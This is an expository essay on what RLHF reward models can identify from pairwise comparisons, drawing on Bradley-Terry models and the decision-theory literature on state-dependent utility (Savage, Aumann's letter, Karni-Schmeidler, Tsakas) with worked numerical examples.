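# State-dependent utility and what reward models can identify from pairwise comparisons

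## Reward models, comparisons and the meaning of identification

A reward model assigns a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. To train one, developers have people read two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they think is better, then fit the reward model so that chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The developers then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its scores are often treated as a measure of what people value. Economists and decision theorists have long studied what choices can reveal about values. One of their harder cases is state-dependent utility, where the same outcome is worth more in some circumstances than in others, and their results are directly relevant to what a reward model can learn.

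This kind of training no longer always uses a reward model. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code, developers can use the result as the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. Learned reward models remain in use for open-ended helpfulness, most of which no program can check, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026). *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most model providers still depend heavily on RLHF from pairwise comparisons and disclose little about how they do it.

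### From a comparison to a score

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models, in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response names Jacob Zuma, while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and recommends checking a recent source. The user prefers the second. Standard reward-model training uses the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not the reason for the choice, so the same data could come from someone who cared about accuracy or someone who just liked the longer answer.

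Companies collect such choices in bulk. To train InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions, OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Every pair in a ranking was used as a training comparison, so a ranking of nine responses provided 36 comparisons. Many of the prompts came from customers, and the contractors had to infer the customers' intentions from the text.

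The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that

P(y preferred to y′ given x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are two responses, and r is the score. The function σ converts any number into a probability. The score of y minus the score of y′ therefore equals the log-odds of choosing y, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing y to the probability of choosing y′.

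Suppose 73 people out of 100 prefer response A to response B. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so A's score must be about one point above B's. An even split means a difference of 0. If the difference is 2, 88% choose A, and if it is 3, 95% do.

Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. This agreement rate can be confused with the share of labelers who choose a particular response. If two people each independently pick A with probability 0.73, they agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). If all pairs of responses were alike, 72.6% agreement would need a majority of about 84% on each pair, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1.6.

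The Bradley-Terry formula can be derived from a model of a noisy judge, who perceives each response's score plus some random error and picks the response with the higher total. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, the choice probabilities match the formula exactly if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail.

To fit the scores, developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). In the example of the 100 people, 73 chose A. The loss is lowest when A leads by 1, because the predicted share then matches the observed one. A lead of 0.5 predicts only a 62% majority, so a bigger lead would lower the loss. A lead of 2 predicts 88%, and going from 1 to 2 raises the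 loss on the 27 dissenting labels by more than it lowers the loss on the other 73. Real datasets seldom have a hundred labels on one pair. Items in RLHF are typically unique prompt-response pairs, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, so the network has to estimate each score largely from labels on similar texts.

With the scores in hand, developers train the language model to maximise its expected score minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's response probabilities have moved from those of the reference model it started as. Without it, training can drift towards responses that score highly because the reward model is wrong about them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, make use of the known solution to this problem:

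π(y given x) ∝ π_ref(y given x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π is the trained model and π_ref the reference model. With β = 1, a one-point lead over another response multiplies the relative probability of the leader by about 2.7. With β = 0.5 it multiplies it by 7.4. So the sizes of score differences affect the finished model, and not only their order. The procedure can be very effective: labelers preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

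Direct preference optimisation inverts the formula to fit the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The language model's probabilities still define an implicit reward, which the comparisons leave undetermined in the same ways as an explicit score.

### What it means for a score to be identified

The word "identified" comes from econometrics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes identification as the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from rivals that would produce the same observations. A quantity is identified when the data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. If two values would fit equally well however much data anyone collected, the quantity is not identified.

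A toy case makes this concrete. There are two prompts, with two responses to each, and two candidate score functions:

| Prompt | Response | Score function 1 | Score function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an apology | A | 1 | 1 |
| Write an apology | B | 0 | 0 |
| Give a bread recipe | C | 1 | 11 |
| Give a bread recipe | D | 0 | 10 |

Both functions predict that 73% of people will prefer A to B and that 73% will prefer C to D. Because they give the same probability to every possible label on these two pairs, more such labels would not favour either function. But score function 1 puts A, the better apology, above D, the worse recipe, while score function 2 puts D nine points above A. Nobody compared A with D, and the ten-point difference between the functions' recipe scores cancels when one recipe's score is subtracted from the other's.

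Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, show that this cancellation is general: adding any amount c(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. This amount, the prompt constant, is one of several reward ambiguities that Skalse and co-authors have classified. In a numerical example from Rawat, an operator can keep or replace an engine at low or high mileage. Inferring the rewards from the optimal policy recovers the exact difference between keeping and replacing at both mileages, but the reward levels are wrong by −0.76 at low mileage and +0.10 at high mileage.

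Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal language model, so the ambiguity is harmless for RLHF itself. It becomes a problem when someone treats the score as an absolute level, for instance by averaging scores over prompts to see where a model serves people best. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but this fixes only one constant for the whole model and leaves the separate constant for each prompt undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises judging a reward model by its predictions of new comparisons and its downstream effects, and not interpreting the raw score as an absolute utility.

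Estimation error is a different problem, and more data does reduce it. With 100 independent labels on one pair and 73 choices of A, a 95% confidence interval for the score difference runs from roughly 0.55 to 1.45. With 10,000 labels and the same share, it runs from about 0.95 to 1.04. The extra labels leave the gap between A and D in the toy case as undetermined as before. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) separates the two problems in the same way. It examines what the fit converges to with unlimited data, and then how quickly it converges, which depends on how decisive the choices are and how well the comparisons link the responses.

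Identification also depends on the assumptions, which can be wrong. Under Bradley-Terry, a 95% majority implies a score gap three times as large as a 73% majority does. If the judge's errors followed a normal distribution instead, the gap would be about 2.7 times as large. Sometimes no scores fit the comparisons. Suppose 73% prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer C to A. Under Bradley-Terry, A would have to score one point above B, B one point above C, and C one point above A, which is impossible.

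Training still produces scores in such a case. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest, on average, to the true choice probabilities. For the circle, with all pairs compared equally often, that model gives all three items the same score. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains an example in which the majority on every pair agrees with the underlying ranking, but the closest model still puts two items in the wrong order, an error that more data would not correct.

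### Three meanings of "state", and the menu

This matters in practice because developers also use scores in conditions that differ from those under which people gave the labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, uses an existing public reward model to score a new model's responses, with no new human labels. Conditions changed even within the InstructGPT project, where labelers put helpfulness first when labeling for training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

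Some changes reduce a reward model's accuracy only slightly. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on data from four-fifths of their labelers and tested them on data from the rest, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.6%. But all the labelers had passed the same screening and worked on the same project, so the result tells us much more about a change of person than about a change of circumstances. Circumstances come in several kinds, and the literature calls three of them "states".

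In decision theory, a state of the world is a fact that affects the consequences of a choice and that the chooser may be uncertain about. Someone packing in the morning for an afternoon picnic chooses between hot soup and cold lemonade without knowing what the weather will be, and the soup is worth more if the day is cold. Labelers are often in this position. When a user asks how to get rid of a mole, a response about seeing a dermatologist is valuable if they mean one on their skin but useless if they mean one in their lawn, and the labeler must choose between responses without knowing which. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers, who did not write the users' prompts, could misjudge what a user had intended.

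Annotator state is the condition of the person at the moment of judging, such as fatigue, mood or attention. A shopper buys different food when hungry than after lunch. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure among the conditions under which people make preference judgments. One common remedy, which Liu and colleagues describe, multiplies the score difference between two responses by a reliability factor for each annotator. For a difference of 1, an annotator with a factor of 2 picks the higher-scoring response 88% of the time, and one with a factor of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. This factor can account for carelessness, but not for a tired annotator who begins to prefer short answers. Fatigue has then changed which response that person considers better, and a positive factor cannot reverse the order of two scores.

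In reinforcement learning, "state" means the situation in which an agent acts. For a language model, the state is the prompt or the conversation so far, and the action is the response. Dependence on the prompt is the easiest kind to handle, because the prompt is in the data and r(x, y) can rank the same words differently after different prompts. For example, a joke that suits a birthday card does not suit a letter of condolence. A user's unstated purpose and an annotator's fatigue usually go unrecorded. Anything that influences a label but is missing from the training data is called hidden context.

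A person's choice can also depend on the menu, the set of options available. A café customer who takes a small coffee over a medium may switch to the medium once a large is added, even if the weather, the customer's mood and the conversation at the counter stay the same. In a pairwise comparison the menu has two options. InstructGPT's labelers, however, saw between four and nine responses when they produced the rankings that Ouyang and colleagues split into pairs. Treating each pair as if the labeler had seen only those two responses assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the relative odds of choosing two options do not depend on what else is on the menu.

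## Decision theory: why choices do not separate beliefs from state-dependent utilities

Someone who packs hot soup for a picnic may think a cold afternoon is likely, or may think it unlikely but value hot soup so much on a cold day that they pack it anyway. An onlooker sees the same choice either way. When the value of an outcome can depend on the state of the world, no number of choices between acts (options whose consequences depend on the state) will separate the chooser's beliefs from their values. Similarly, a labeler comparing answers to a question about a mole may prefer the one that suggests a dermatologist because they think the user probably meant a skin mole, or only because a bad answer would do more harm if the user did.

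Decision theorists ran into this problem while trying to measure how likely a person thinks an event is by watching which bets the person accepts. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that the problem is just as serious when measuring values, because an error about either beliefs or values produces a matching error about the other.

### How Savage reads beliefs from bets

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage describes a person choosing among acts. An act f gives a consequence f(s) in each state s. "$100 if the operation succeeds, nothing if it fails" is an act. Savage lists seven postulates about the person's preferences and proves that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising subjective expected utility:

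V(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)).

Here p(s) is the probability the person gives to state s, u is the utility of a consequence, and the sum runs over all states. (Savage's theorem requires infinitely many states, so an integral replaces the sum, but later theorists have proved finite versions.) The utility function is state-independent, meaning that $100 has the same utility in every state.

The two postulates that matter most here are P3, on the ranking of consequences, and P4, on the size of the prize. Under P3, someone who prefers $100 to $50 as a sure thing must also prefer getting $100 to getting $50 in any particular event, unless the event is "null", meaning that they never care what they receive in it. Under P4, someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than if the home team wins at football must have the same preference when the prize is $9.

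P4 allows Savage to use a person's choices between bets to rank events by likelihood. Comparing an event with lottery tickets turns the ranking into numbers. Suppose a person would rather win $100 if an operation succeeds than hold six of the ten tickets in a lottery for $100, but would rather hold seven tickets than bet on the operation. Their probability of success is then between 0.6 and 0.7, and a lottery with more tickets would narrow the range.

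In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter way to derive probabilities from preferences, by building known odds into the theory. Their acts pay out lottery tickets instead of fixed consequences, so they can infer a person's probabilities from attitudes to lotteries and uncertain acts together, as lecture notes from MIT explain. If a person is indifferent between "$100 if the operation succeeds" and a ticket with a 65% chance of $100, they give success a probability of 0.65. Anscombe and Aumann also assume state-independence, meaning that a person who prefers one lottery to another in one state prefers it in every state that is not null.

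In both theorems, the probabilities are unique, and the utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit, like a temperature scale. These uniqueness results are not enough to identify beliefs.

### Why other probabilities fit equally well

Now let utility depend on the state, so that u(s, x) is the utility of consequence x in state s. The person maximises

V(f) = Σ p(s) · u(s, f(s)).

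Pick any other probabilities q, as long as q(s) is above zero wherever p(s) is. Define a new utility function v by dividing out the change:

v(s, x) = p(s) · u(s, x) / q(s).

Someone with beliefs q and utilities v would give act f the value

Σ q(s) · v(s, f(s)) = Σ q(s) · p(s) · u(s, f(s)) / q(s) = Σ p(s) · u(s, f(s)).

The q's cancel. Every act has exactly the value it had before, so every choice is the same too.

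Here are two picnickers who differ in this way:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cold day | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Utility of soup, if cold / if warm | 8 / 3 | 16 / 2 |
| Utility of lemonade, if cold / if warm | 2 / 6 | 4 / 4 |
| Expected utility of soup | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Expected utility of lemonade | 4 | 4 |

Ben thinks a cold day is half as likely as Ana does, but Ben's utilities for a cold day are twice as large as Ana's. For a warm day, Ben's probability is one and a half times Ana's, and Ben's utilities are two-thirds as large. The differences in utility offset the differences in probability, so if the same pattern holds for every other dish, the two will pack the same lunch from any hamper.

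What choices can fix is the product p(s) · u(s, x), and even that only up to two kinds of change. Multiplying all the products by the same positive number alters nothing, because it stretches the value of every act equally. Nor does adding a constant b(s) to every product in state s, since each act then gains the same total. The constants may differ from state to state, so Ana's choice of lunch does not show whether Ana would rather have a cold day or a warm one. (The prompt constant drops out of comparisons between responses in much the same way.)

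Choices can still reveal how probability-weighted utility differences within one state compare with those in another. For both picnickers, after weighting by probability, soup beats lemonade by 3 points on a cold day and loses by 1.5 on a warm day. With enough other acts to compare, an observer could establish that the cold-day difference counts for twice as much as the warm-day one. No choice reveals whether this is because cold days seem more likely or because lunch matters more on them.

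Savage's postulates do not rule this out, although P3 and P4 seem to say that utility does not depend on the state. Together with the other postulates, they require the utilities in any two states that matter to the person to be the same function up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. But the multiplier can differ between states, and the switch from p to q needs only that. More directly, the postulates are conditions on preferences, and p with u describes the same preferences as q with v, so if one description satisfies the postulates, the other does too.

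Savage's uniqueness claim is therefore true only if we assume a *state-independent* utility function, in which case exactly one set of probabilities fits a person's choices. The economist Edi Karni, quoted by Baccelli (2019) in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, calls state-independence a convention that "is not implied by the axioms". Baccelli shows that without this convention, we can conclude only that a person gives positive probability to any event in which they care what they receive, and not which of two such events they think is more likely.

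### Dollars and yen

In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane give an example in which the convention determines the probabilities an observer infers. A dollar buys 100 yen in the first of three states, 125 in the second and 150 in the third. A person whose utility is proportional to money is indifferent between bets that pay $1 in the first, second or third state. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same in every state concludes that the person thinks the states equally likely.

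Another observer offers the same person bets in yen. A dollar in the first state is just 100 yen in that state, so the person must be indifferent between 100 yen in the first state, 125 yen in the second and 150 yen in the third. If a yen is worth the same in every state, then

100 · p₁ = 125 · p₂ = 150 · p₃,

and since the three probabilities add up to 1, they must be about 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270.

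| State | Yen per dollar | Probability from dollar bets | Probability from yen bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.333 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 125 | 0.333 | 0.324 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.333 | 0.270 |

The person has not changed their mind or broken any postulate, and both observers have applied the method correctly. The observers disagree because a dollar and a yen cannot both have constant value across states when the exchange rate varies. The bets do not show which currency has constant value, if either does.

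Looking at what the money buys, instead of at either currency, does not solve the problem. The observers would then need to know whether a loaf of bread is worth the same in every state, and bets on bread cannot settle that any better than bets on dollars. More generally, Hill (2009) concludes in *When is there state independence?* that whether a person's preferences fit a state-independent utility function at all can depend on which acts the theorist counts as constant, and works out the conditions under which a suitable set of constant acts exists. In the currency example there are at least two such sets, and they give different probabilities.

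### Aumann's letter and the four husbands

The problem of separating beliefs from state-dependent utilities became famous among decision theorists through an example in a letter that Aumann wrote to Savage on 8 January 1971, published in 1987. A man's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. Suppose someone offers the husband a choice between $100 if she survives and $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Even if he thinks her chances are exactly even, he may well bet on survival, because he would have little use for the money without her. An observer who assumed that the money was worth the same to him either way would conclude that he thought she was more likely to survive than not.

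Baccelli considers four ways in which this husband, now called Mr Smith, might react to his wife's death. In each, Mr Smith maximises expected utility and has a definite belief about the operation, and $x is worth x to him if she lives. The four cases differ only in what $x is worth to him if she dies.

| If she dies, Mr Smith is | Worth of $x if she dies | His probability that she lives | What Savage's method finds | Postulate violated |
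|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent ranking of events | P4 |
| Ascetic | −x | 2/3 | Her death ranks below an impossible event | P3 |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | She is certain to live | None |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | She lives with probability 2/3 | None |

The cautious husband would give up his ambitious projects if he lost his wife, so large sums would mean less to him. His utility for $x would be √x if she died and x if she lived. He can bet that the operation fails, which he gives probability 1/2, or that it succeeds and a one-in-five draw also comes up, which he gives probability 1/10. With $100 at stake, the bet on failure is worth 1/2 × √100 = 5 and the other bet is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10, so he prefers to bet on the less likely event. With $9 at stake, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers to bet on failure. P4 forbids this reversal,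 though it is not irrational. As Baccelli observes, P4 in effect requires the same attitude to risk in every state, which is a condition for the measurement to work.

If his wife died, the ascetic husband would turn to prayer and want to be rid of money. Overall, he still likes being richer, since a certain $90 is worth ⅔ × 90 − ⅓ × 90 = 30 to him. But a bet that pays $90 if his wife dies is worth −30, so he would rather bet on an impossible event, which is worth 0. This violates P3 but not P4, because the size of the prize never changes which event he prefers to bet on. Theorists often call P4 the stronger, "cardinal" form of state-independence and P3 the weaker, "ordinal" form. Baccelli uses this case to show that the labels mislead, since someone can satisfy P4 and still violate P3.

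In these two cases the method's failure is at least visible, but in the case of the devastated husband it is not. Nothing would matter to him if his wife died, so he never bets on her death, and Savage's method assigns it probability zero, even though he thinks she is as likely to die as to live. His bets look exactly like those of a man with ordinary tastes who is sure that his wife will live.

If his wife died, the downhearted husband would enjoy everything half as much. He gives her a ½ chance of living, so a dollar if she lives is worth ½ × 1 to him and a dollar if she dies is worth ½ × ½, a ratio of two to one. Savage's method attributes the whole ratio to belief, so it gives a probability of 2/3 that she lives. Anscombe and Aumann's lottery tickets give the same answer, because he is indifferent between $100 if she lives and a ticket with a two-thirds chance of $100. As in the picnic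 example, he satisfies every postulate, but the method gives a precise but incorrect probability.

### Savage's reply

Savage conceded in the correspondence that the problem was serious, writing "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas, 2022, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*). But he also argued that the case had been described badly, because the real consequences for Mr Smith are "$100 and my wife is alive" and "$100 and my wife has died", rather than just "$100". On this view, the theorist should keep adding detail until each consequence has the same value in every state where it occurs. Utility is then state-independent again, and Mr Smith no longer violates the theory's assumptions.

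But Savage's theory requires preferences over *every* way of assigning consequences to states. Take two sums of money, $0 and $100, and two outcomes of the operation. These give four consequences, such as "$100 and she is alive", and 4 × 4 = 16 acts, or ways to assign one consequence to success and one to failure. Only four of these acts could ever occur. The other twelve include absurd ones, such as receiving "$100 and she is alive" if the operation kills her. With three outcomes instead of two, only one act in 27 is possible.

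Worse, every constant act is now impossible, because it gives the same consequence in both states and every consequence mentions how the operation went. P3 and P4 both rely on constant acts to define which consequence is better. Redescription would identify Mr Smith's beliefs if he could rank the impossible acts, but no one can offer him a real choice between them, and the theory was meant to work from choices.

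Later work has not satisfactorily resolved this problem. *A Note on States and Acts* considers three ways of handling such incoherent acts and finds each unsatisfactory, because each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs. Baccelli objects that if theorists may always redescribe consequences until state-dependence disappears, P3 and P4 can never fail, so it is odd to present them as postulates that a person might or might not satisfy. Economists who study insurance treat state-dependent utility as normal, because money can be worth more or less to someone who is ill.

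### Whether the true belief matters

Some theorists have questioned whether it matters that choices do not separate beliefs from utilities. On this view, which Tsakas describes as an early one, state-independent utility is a convenient normalisation. The probabilities that come with it may differ from the person's actual beliefs, but they predict the same choices among acts, which was the aim. Others go further and stop separating belief from value, working only with the products of probability and utility.

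That is a fair position for someone who only wants to predict more bets of the same kind. Tsakas replies that people often want to know someone's beliefs for other purposes. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices wants to act on the expert's opinion, not predict whether the expert will buy a house. If the expert's own stakes distort that opinion, it is a poor guide for the investor.

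Even prediction can go wrong when circumstances change, though new evidence alone need not cause this. The downhearted husband's true probability that the operation will succeed is 1/2, and his measured probability is 2/3. If he sees a test result that is nine times as likely when the operation is going to succeed, his true odds go from 1:1 to 9:1. Doubling them, because money is worth twice as much to him if his wife lives, gives 18:1. The measured odds go from 2:1 to 18:1, so the two descriptions still agree.

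Suppose instead that a surgeon he trusts tells him the chance of survival is 90%, and he adopts that figure. He will now value a dollar if she lives 18 times as much as a dollar if she dies, while the state-independent description predicts 9 times. The two descriptions matched before only because the state-independent one had an error in the belief that offset its error in the utilities, and the new belief removes that offset. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, by Karni, makes a related point about insurance: a model can represent a client's preferences correctly and still cause trouble if it ascribes the wrong probabilities to a client who can affect the risk. Karni also writes that accepting state-independence for the sake of mathematical elegance "is not good scholarship".

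### When the chooser can influence the state

Mr Smith cannot affect the outcome of the operation. Economists use the term moral hazard for cases where the chooser can affect the event, as when a homeowner with generous fire insurance grows careless. Moral hazard seems at first to be another obstacle to measuring beliefs. An archer who stands to win $100 by missing a target can miss on purpose, so we learn little from the bet about how good a shot the archer is.

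Yet Jacques Drèze, who published the Aumann–Savage letters, argued that influence is what makes beliefs measurable, and the algebra shows why. The switch from p to q multiplies each state's probability by some number t(s) and divides its utilities by the same number. The new probabilities must still add up to 1. If the probability of an event is fixed at 1/2, this gives a single equation, ½t₁ + ½t₂ = 1, which has endless solutions. Now take a manager who can push the probability of a colleague's employee being promoted down to 1/4 or up to 3/4 by what she says about them. The new probabilities have to add up to 1 in both cases:

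¼t₁ + ¾t₂ = 1 and ¾t₁ + ¼t₂ = 1.

The only solution is t₁ = t₂ = 1, so p is unique. This assumes that the manager cares which recommendation she gives only because of its effect on the promotion.

Drèze and Rustichini (2004) prove a general version. The observer sees only the person's choices among bets, not what they do to influence events. If the person can shift the probabilities in every direction, those choices identify the whole set of probabilities available to them, and the state-dependent utilities to the same extent. If the person can shift them in only some directions, identification is partial. Suppose there are three states and the manager can move probability between the first two, but the probability of the third stays at 1/3 whatever she does. The multipliers for the first two must then be equal, but the one for the third can still differ from them. Drèze even said that a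 subjective probability can be defined precisely "only when that probability is chosen by the decision-maker".

Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, disputes that a person's influence over events is enough in general to separate their beliefs from their utilities, partly because the observer has to know that the influence exists. Baccelli proves that, in the simplest version of the theory, someone who secretly steers events towards the best payoff makes exactly the same bets as someone with no influence who considers several probability estimates and always judges a bet by the one most favourable to it. A set of probabilities recovered from such bets could therefore describe either what the person can bring about or how optimistic they are.

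Baccelli argues in the companion paper that influence over events isn't necessary for recovering beliefs from choices either. Some people have no single estimate of how likely an event is, and judge each bet by the least favourable of several. The multiplied probabilities must then add up to 1 for every estimate, which restricts the multipliers just as the manager's two options did. Ordinary expected utility, with one fixed estimate, is the model most exposed to the problem. Mr Smith has a single estimate of his wife's chances and no way to change them, so recovering his beliefs requires evidence other than his bets on the operation.

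## Decision theory: what further data would identify

Mr Smith's bets determine only the product of how likely he thinks an outcome is and how much money would be worth to him if it happened. An observer who learned one factor some other way could divide to get the other. Theorists have found several ways to learn one of the factors, but each requires either data beyond his bets on the operation or an assumption that cannot be tested with those bets.

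### Supplying the probabilities

One approach is to tell Mr Smith which probabilities to use, so that his own beliefs don't affect his choices. Karni and Schmeidler (1980) do this with "prize-state lotteries" in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, a working paper published in a journal in 2016. These lotteries assign probabilities to pairs of a prize and a state, such as "$100 and she lives" or "$0 and she dies".

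Take the downhearted husband, who gives his wife an even chance and would enjoy money half as much if she died. In real bets he is indifferent between $50 if she lives and $100 if she dies. Now ask him to imagine that her chance of survival is one in three, and to choose between $100 if she lives and $100 if she dies. He is indifferent again. Write a for the worth of a dollar if she lives, b for its worth if she dies, and p for his actual probability that she lives. The hypothetical choice gives

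⅓ · 100a = ⅔ · 100b, so a = 2b.

Putting this into the real bet gives

p · 50a = (1 − p) · 100b, so p = ½.

Savage's method put it at 2/3.

The general theorem covers any finite number of states and prizes. The person must have preferences over both ordinary acts and prize-state lotteries. Each set of preferences must be complete and transitive, and must satisfy the usual independence and continuity axioms of expected utility. The person must also not be indifferent among all acts. A consistency axiom links the two sets. If two hypothetical lotteries give every state some chance and differ only in what happens in one state, which the person thinks possible, the person must rank them as they rank the corresponding acts. For example, if Mr Smith prefers $100 to $50 in the event of his wife's death when he chooses between bets, he must have the same preference when he compares hypothetical lotteries.

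The proof compares the two sets of preferences state by state. Within each state, both sets must yield the same utility scale, except that the one from real acts may be stretched by some factor. That factor reflects the weight the person gives the state, so the factors, rescaled to add up to 1, are the person's probabilities. These probabilities are unique if, for every state, the person strictly prefers some hypothetical lottery to another that differs from it only in that state. The method also recovers whether Mr Smith would rather have "$0 and she lives" or "$100 and she dies", which bets never reveal.

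The devastated husband fails the uniqueness condition, because no prize matters to him if his wife dies. But the hypothetical questions distinguish him from a man who is certain that she will live. As Baccelli explains, the certain man still prefers "$100 and she dies" to "$0 and she dies". The devastated husband is indifferent between the two, so his answers don't identify the probability he assigns to her death.

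A developer could put similar questions to labelers. The developer would tell a labeler that some percentage of the users who ask about a mole mean one on their skin, then vary that percentage to find where the labeler switches from the gardening answer to the one about a dermatologist. A switch at 10% would mean that getting the right answer matters nine times as much to the labeler in the skin case as in the lawn case.

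These calculations assume that people adopt the stated odds. In 1983 Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind published a version that used only comparisons under one stipulated set of probabilities, but Baccelli reports a later proof that such comparisons don't make beliefs unique. They have the same structure as ordinary bets, so they allow the same trade-off between probability and utility. Karni and Schmeidler's theorem therefore needs preferences between lotteries whose odds conflict, including the choice between "$100 and she lives" and "$0 and she dies", which nobody can offer Mr Smith.

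Karni and Schmeidler concede that situations involving such choices are hard to imagine, but they argue that the comparisons are not far-fetched. A football fan can decide in advance to watch at home unless the forecast chance of rain is below 10%. The fan is still comparing options under the same odds, but a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land chooses between different odds of dying. Unlike Mr Smith, however, the traveller can influence the outcome. Schervish and colleagues, who devised the example of dollars and yen, prove a similar theorem in which an imagined experiment determines both the prize and the state. Their theorem does not require any prize to have constant value, but the acts it uses are also hypothetical.

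### Betting on something else

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, uses only bets that someone could offer. In the main example, a woman's husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, and extra money would be worth more to her if he recovered. He is in a trial that gives half its patients a new drug and half a placebo, and she does not know which he received. Bets on his recovery could not separate her belief that he will recover from the value of money to her if he does, so the observer offers bets on which treatment he received, with payment only if he recovers. In that case, a dollar is worth the same to her whether he received the drug or the placebo, so its unknown value cancels. A second set of bets pays only if he stays paralysed.

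Suppose these bets show that she thinks the chance he had the drug is 80% if he recovers and 40% if he does not. The overall chance must be 50%, because that is how the trial works. If r is her probability that he recovers, then

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5, so r = 0.25.

This figure includes the possible benefit of the drug. Her belief about his recovery without it is her probability of recovery given the placebo. She gives "placebo and recovery" a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 and the placebo a probability of 0.5, so her probability of recovery given the placebo is 0.05 / 0.5 = 10%.

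Dividing out her probabilities then gives her relative utilities. Suppose she is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way would conclude that she thinks he has a 90% chance of recovery. She actually thinks he has a 10% chance, so a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he stays paralysed.

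The trial is what Tsakas calls a proxy, and it has to meet four conditions. Once she knows her husband's health, she must not care which treatment he had. Some result of the proxy, here the placebo, must leave her original belief about his recovery unchanged. Her probability for each treatment must match the known odds. Fourth, her beliefs about the treatment, conditional on each state of his health, must be linearly independent. With two states, this means that she thinks treatment and recovery are related. With more states, the proxy needs at least as many possible results as there are states. Tsakas proves that if the first three conditions hold, her belief is identified if and only if the fourth does.

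Her choices can test only the fourth condition, and only if the first is true. The first would fail if, for example, the drug had side effects that worried her. If she thought a placebo could itself help, the second would fail, and the observer might instead use a gene that half of all men carry and that matters only for recovery. Tsakas compares this to instrumental variables in econometrics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption about one variable with a more defensible one about another. The comparison is a good one, partly because both approaches need an argument from outside the data.

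### Watching choices change with information

Another method uses repeated choices made with different amounts of information. Lu's *Bayesian Identification* (2019) proves that an analyst can recover beliefs and state-dependent utilities from how often people choose each option under two information conditions, provided that one is strictly more informative. If the analyst already knows how the information relates to the states, one condition is enough. UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), the abstract of an earlier talk by Lu, assumes that the person updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and that information changes only beliefs, not tastes.

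As we saw, a single test result does not distinguish the two descriptions of the downhearted husband, but they imply different frequencies for each result. Suppose a nurse bets on many similar operations and, like the husband, enjoys money half as much after a death. Half the patients survive. Before each operation, the nurse sees a test that comes out well for 90% of the patients who will survive and 10% of those who will not. An analyst sees only the nurse's bets before and after the test.

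| | Before the test | After a good result | After a bad result | Average after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars if the patient dies that match one dollar if the patient lives | 2 | 18 | 0.22 | |
| Implied chance of survival, if a dollar is worth the same either way | 67% | 95% | 18% | 56% |
| Implied chance of survival, if a dollar is worth twice as much when the patient lives | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |

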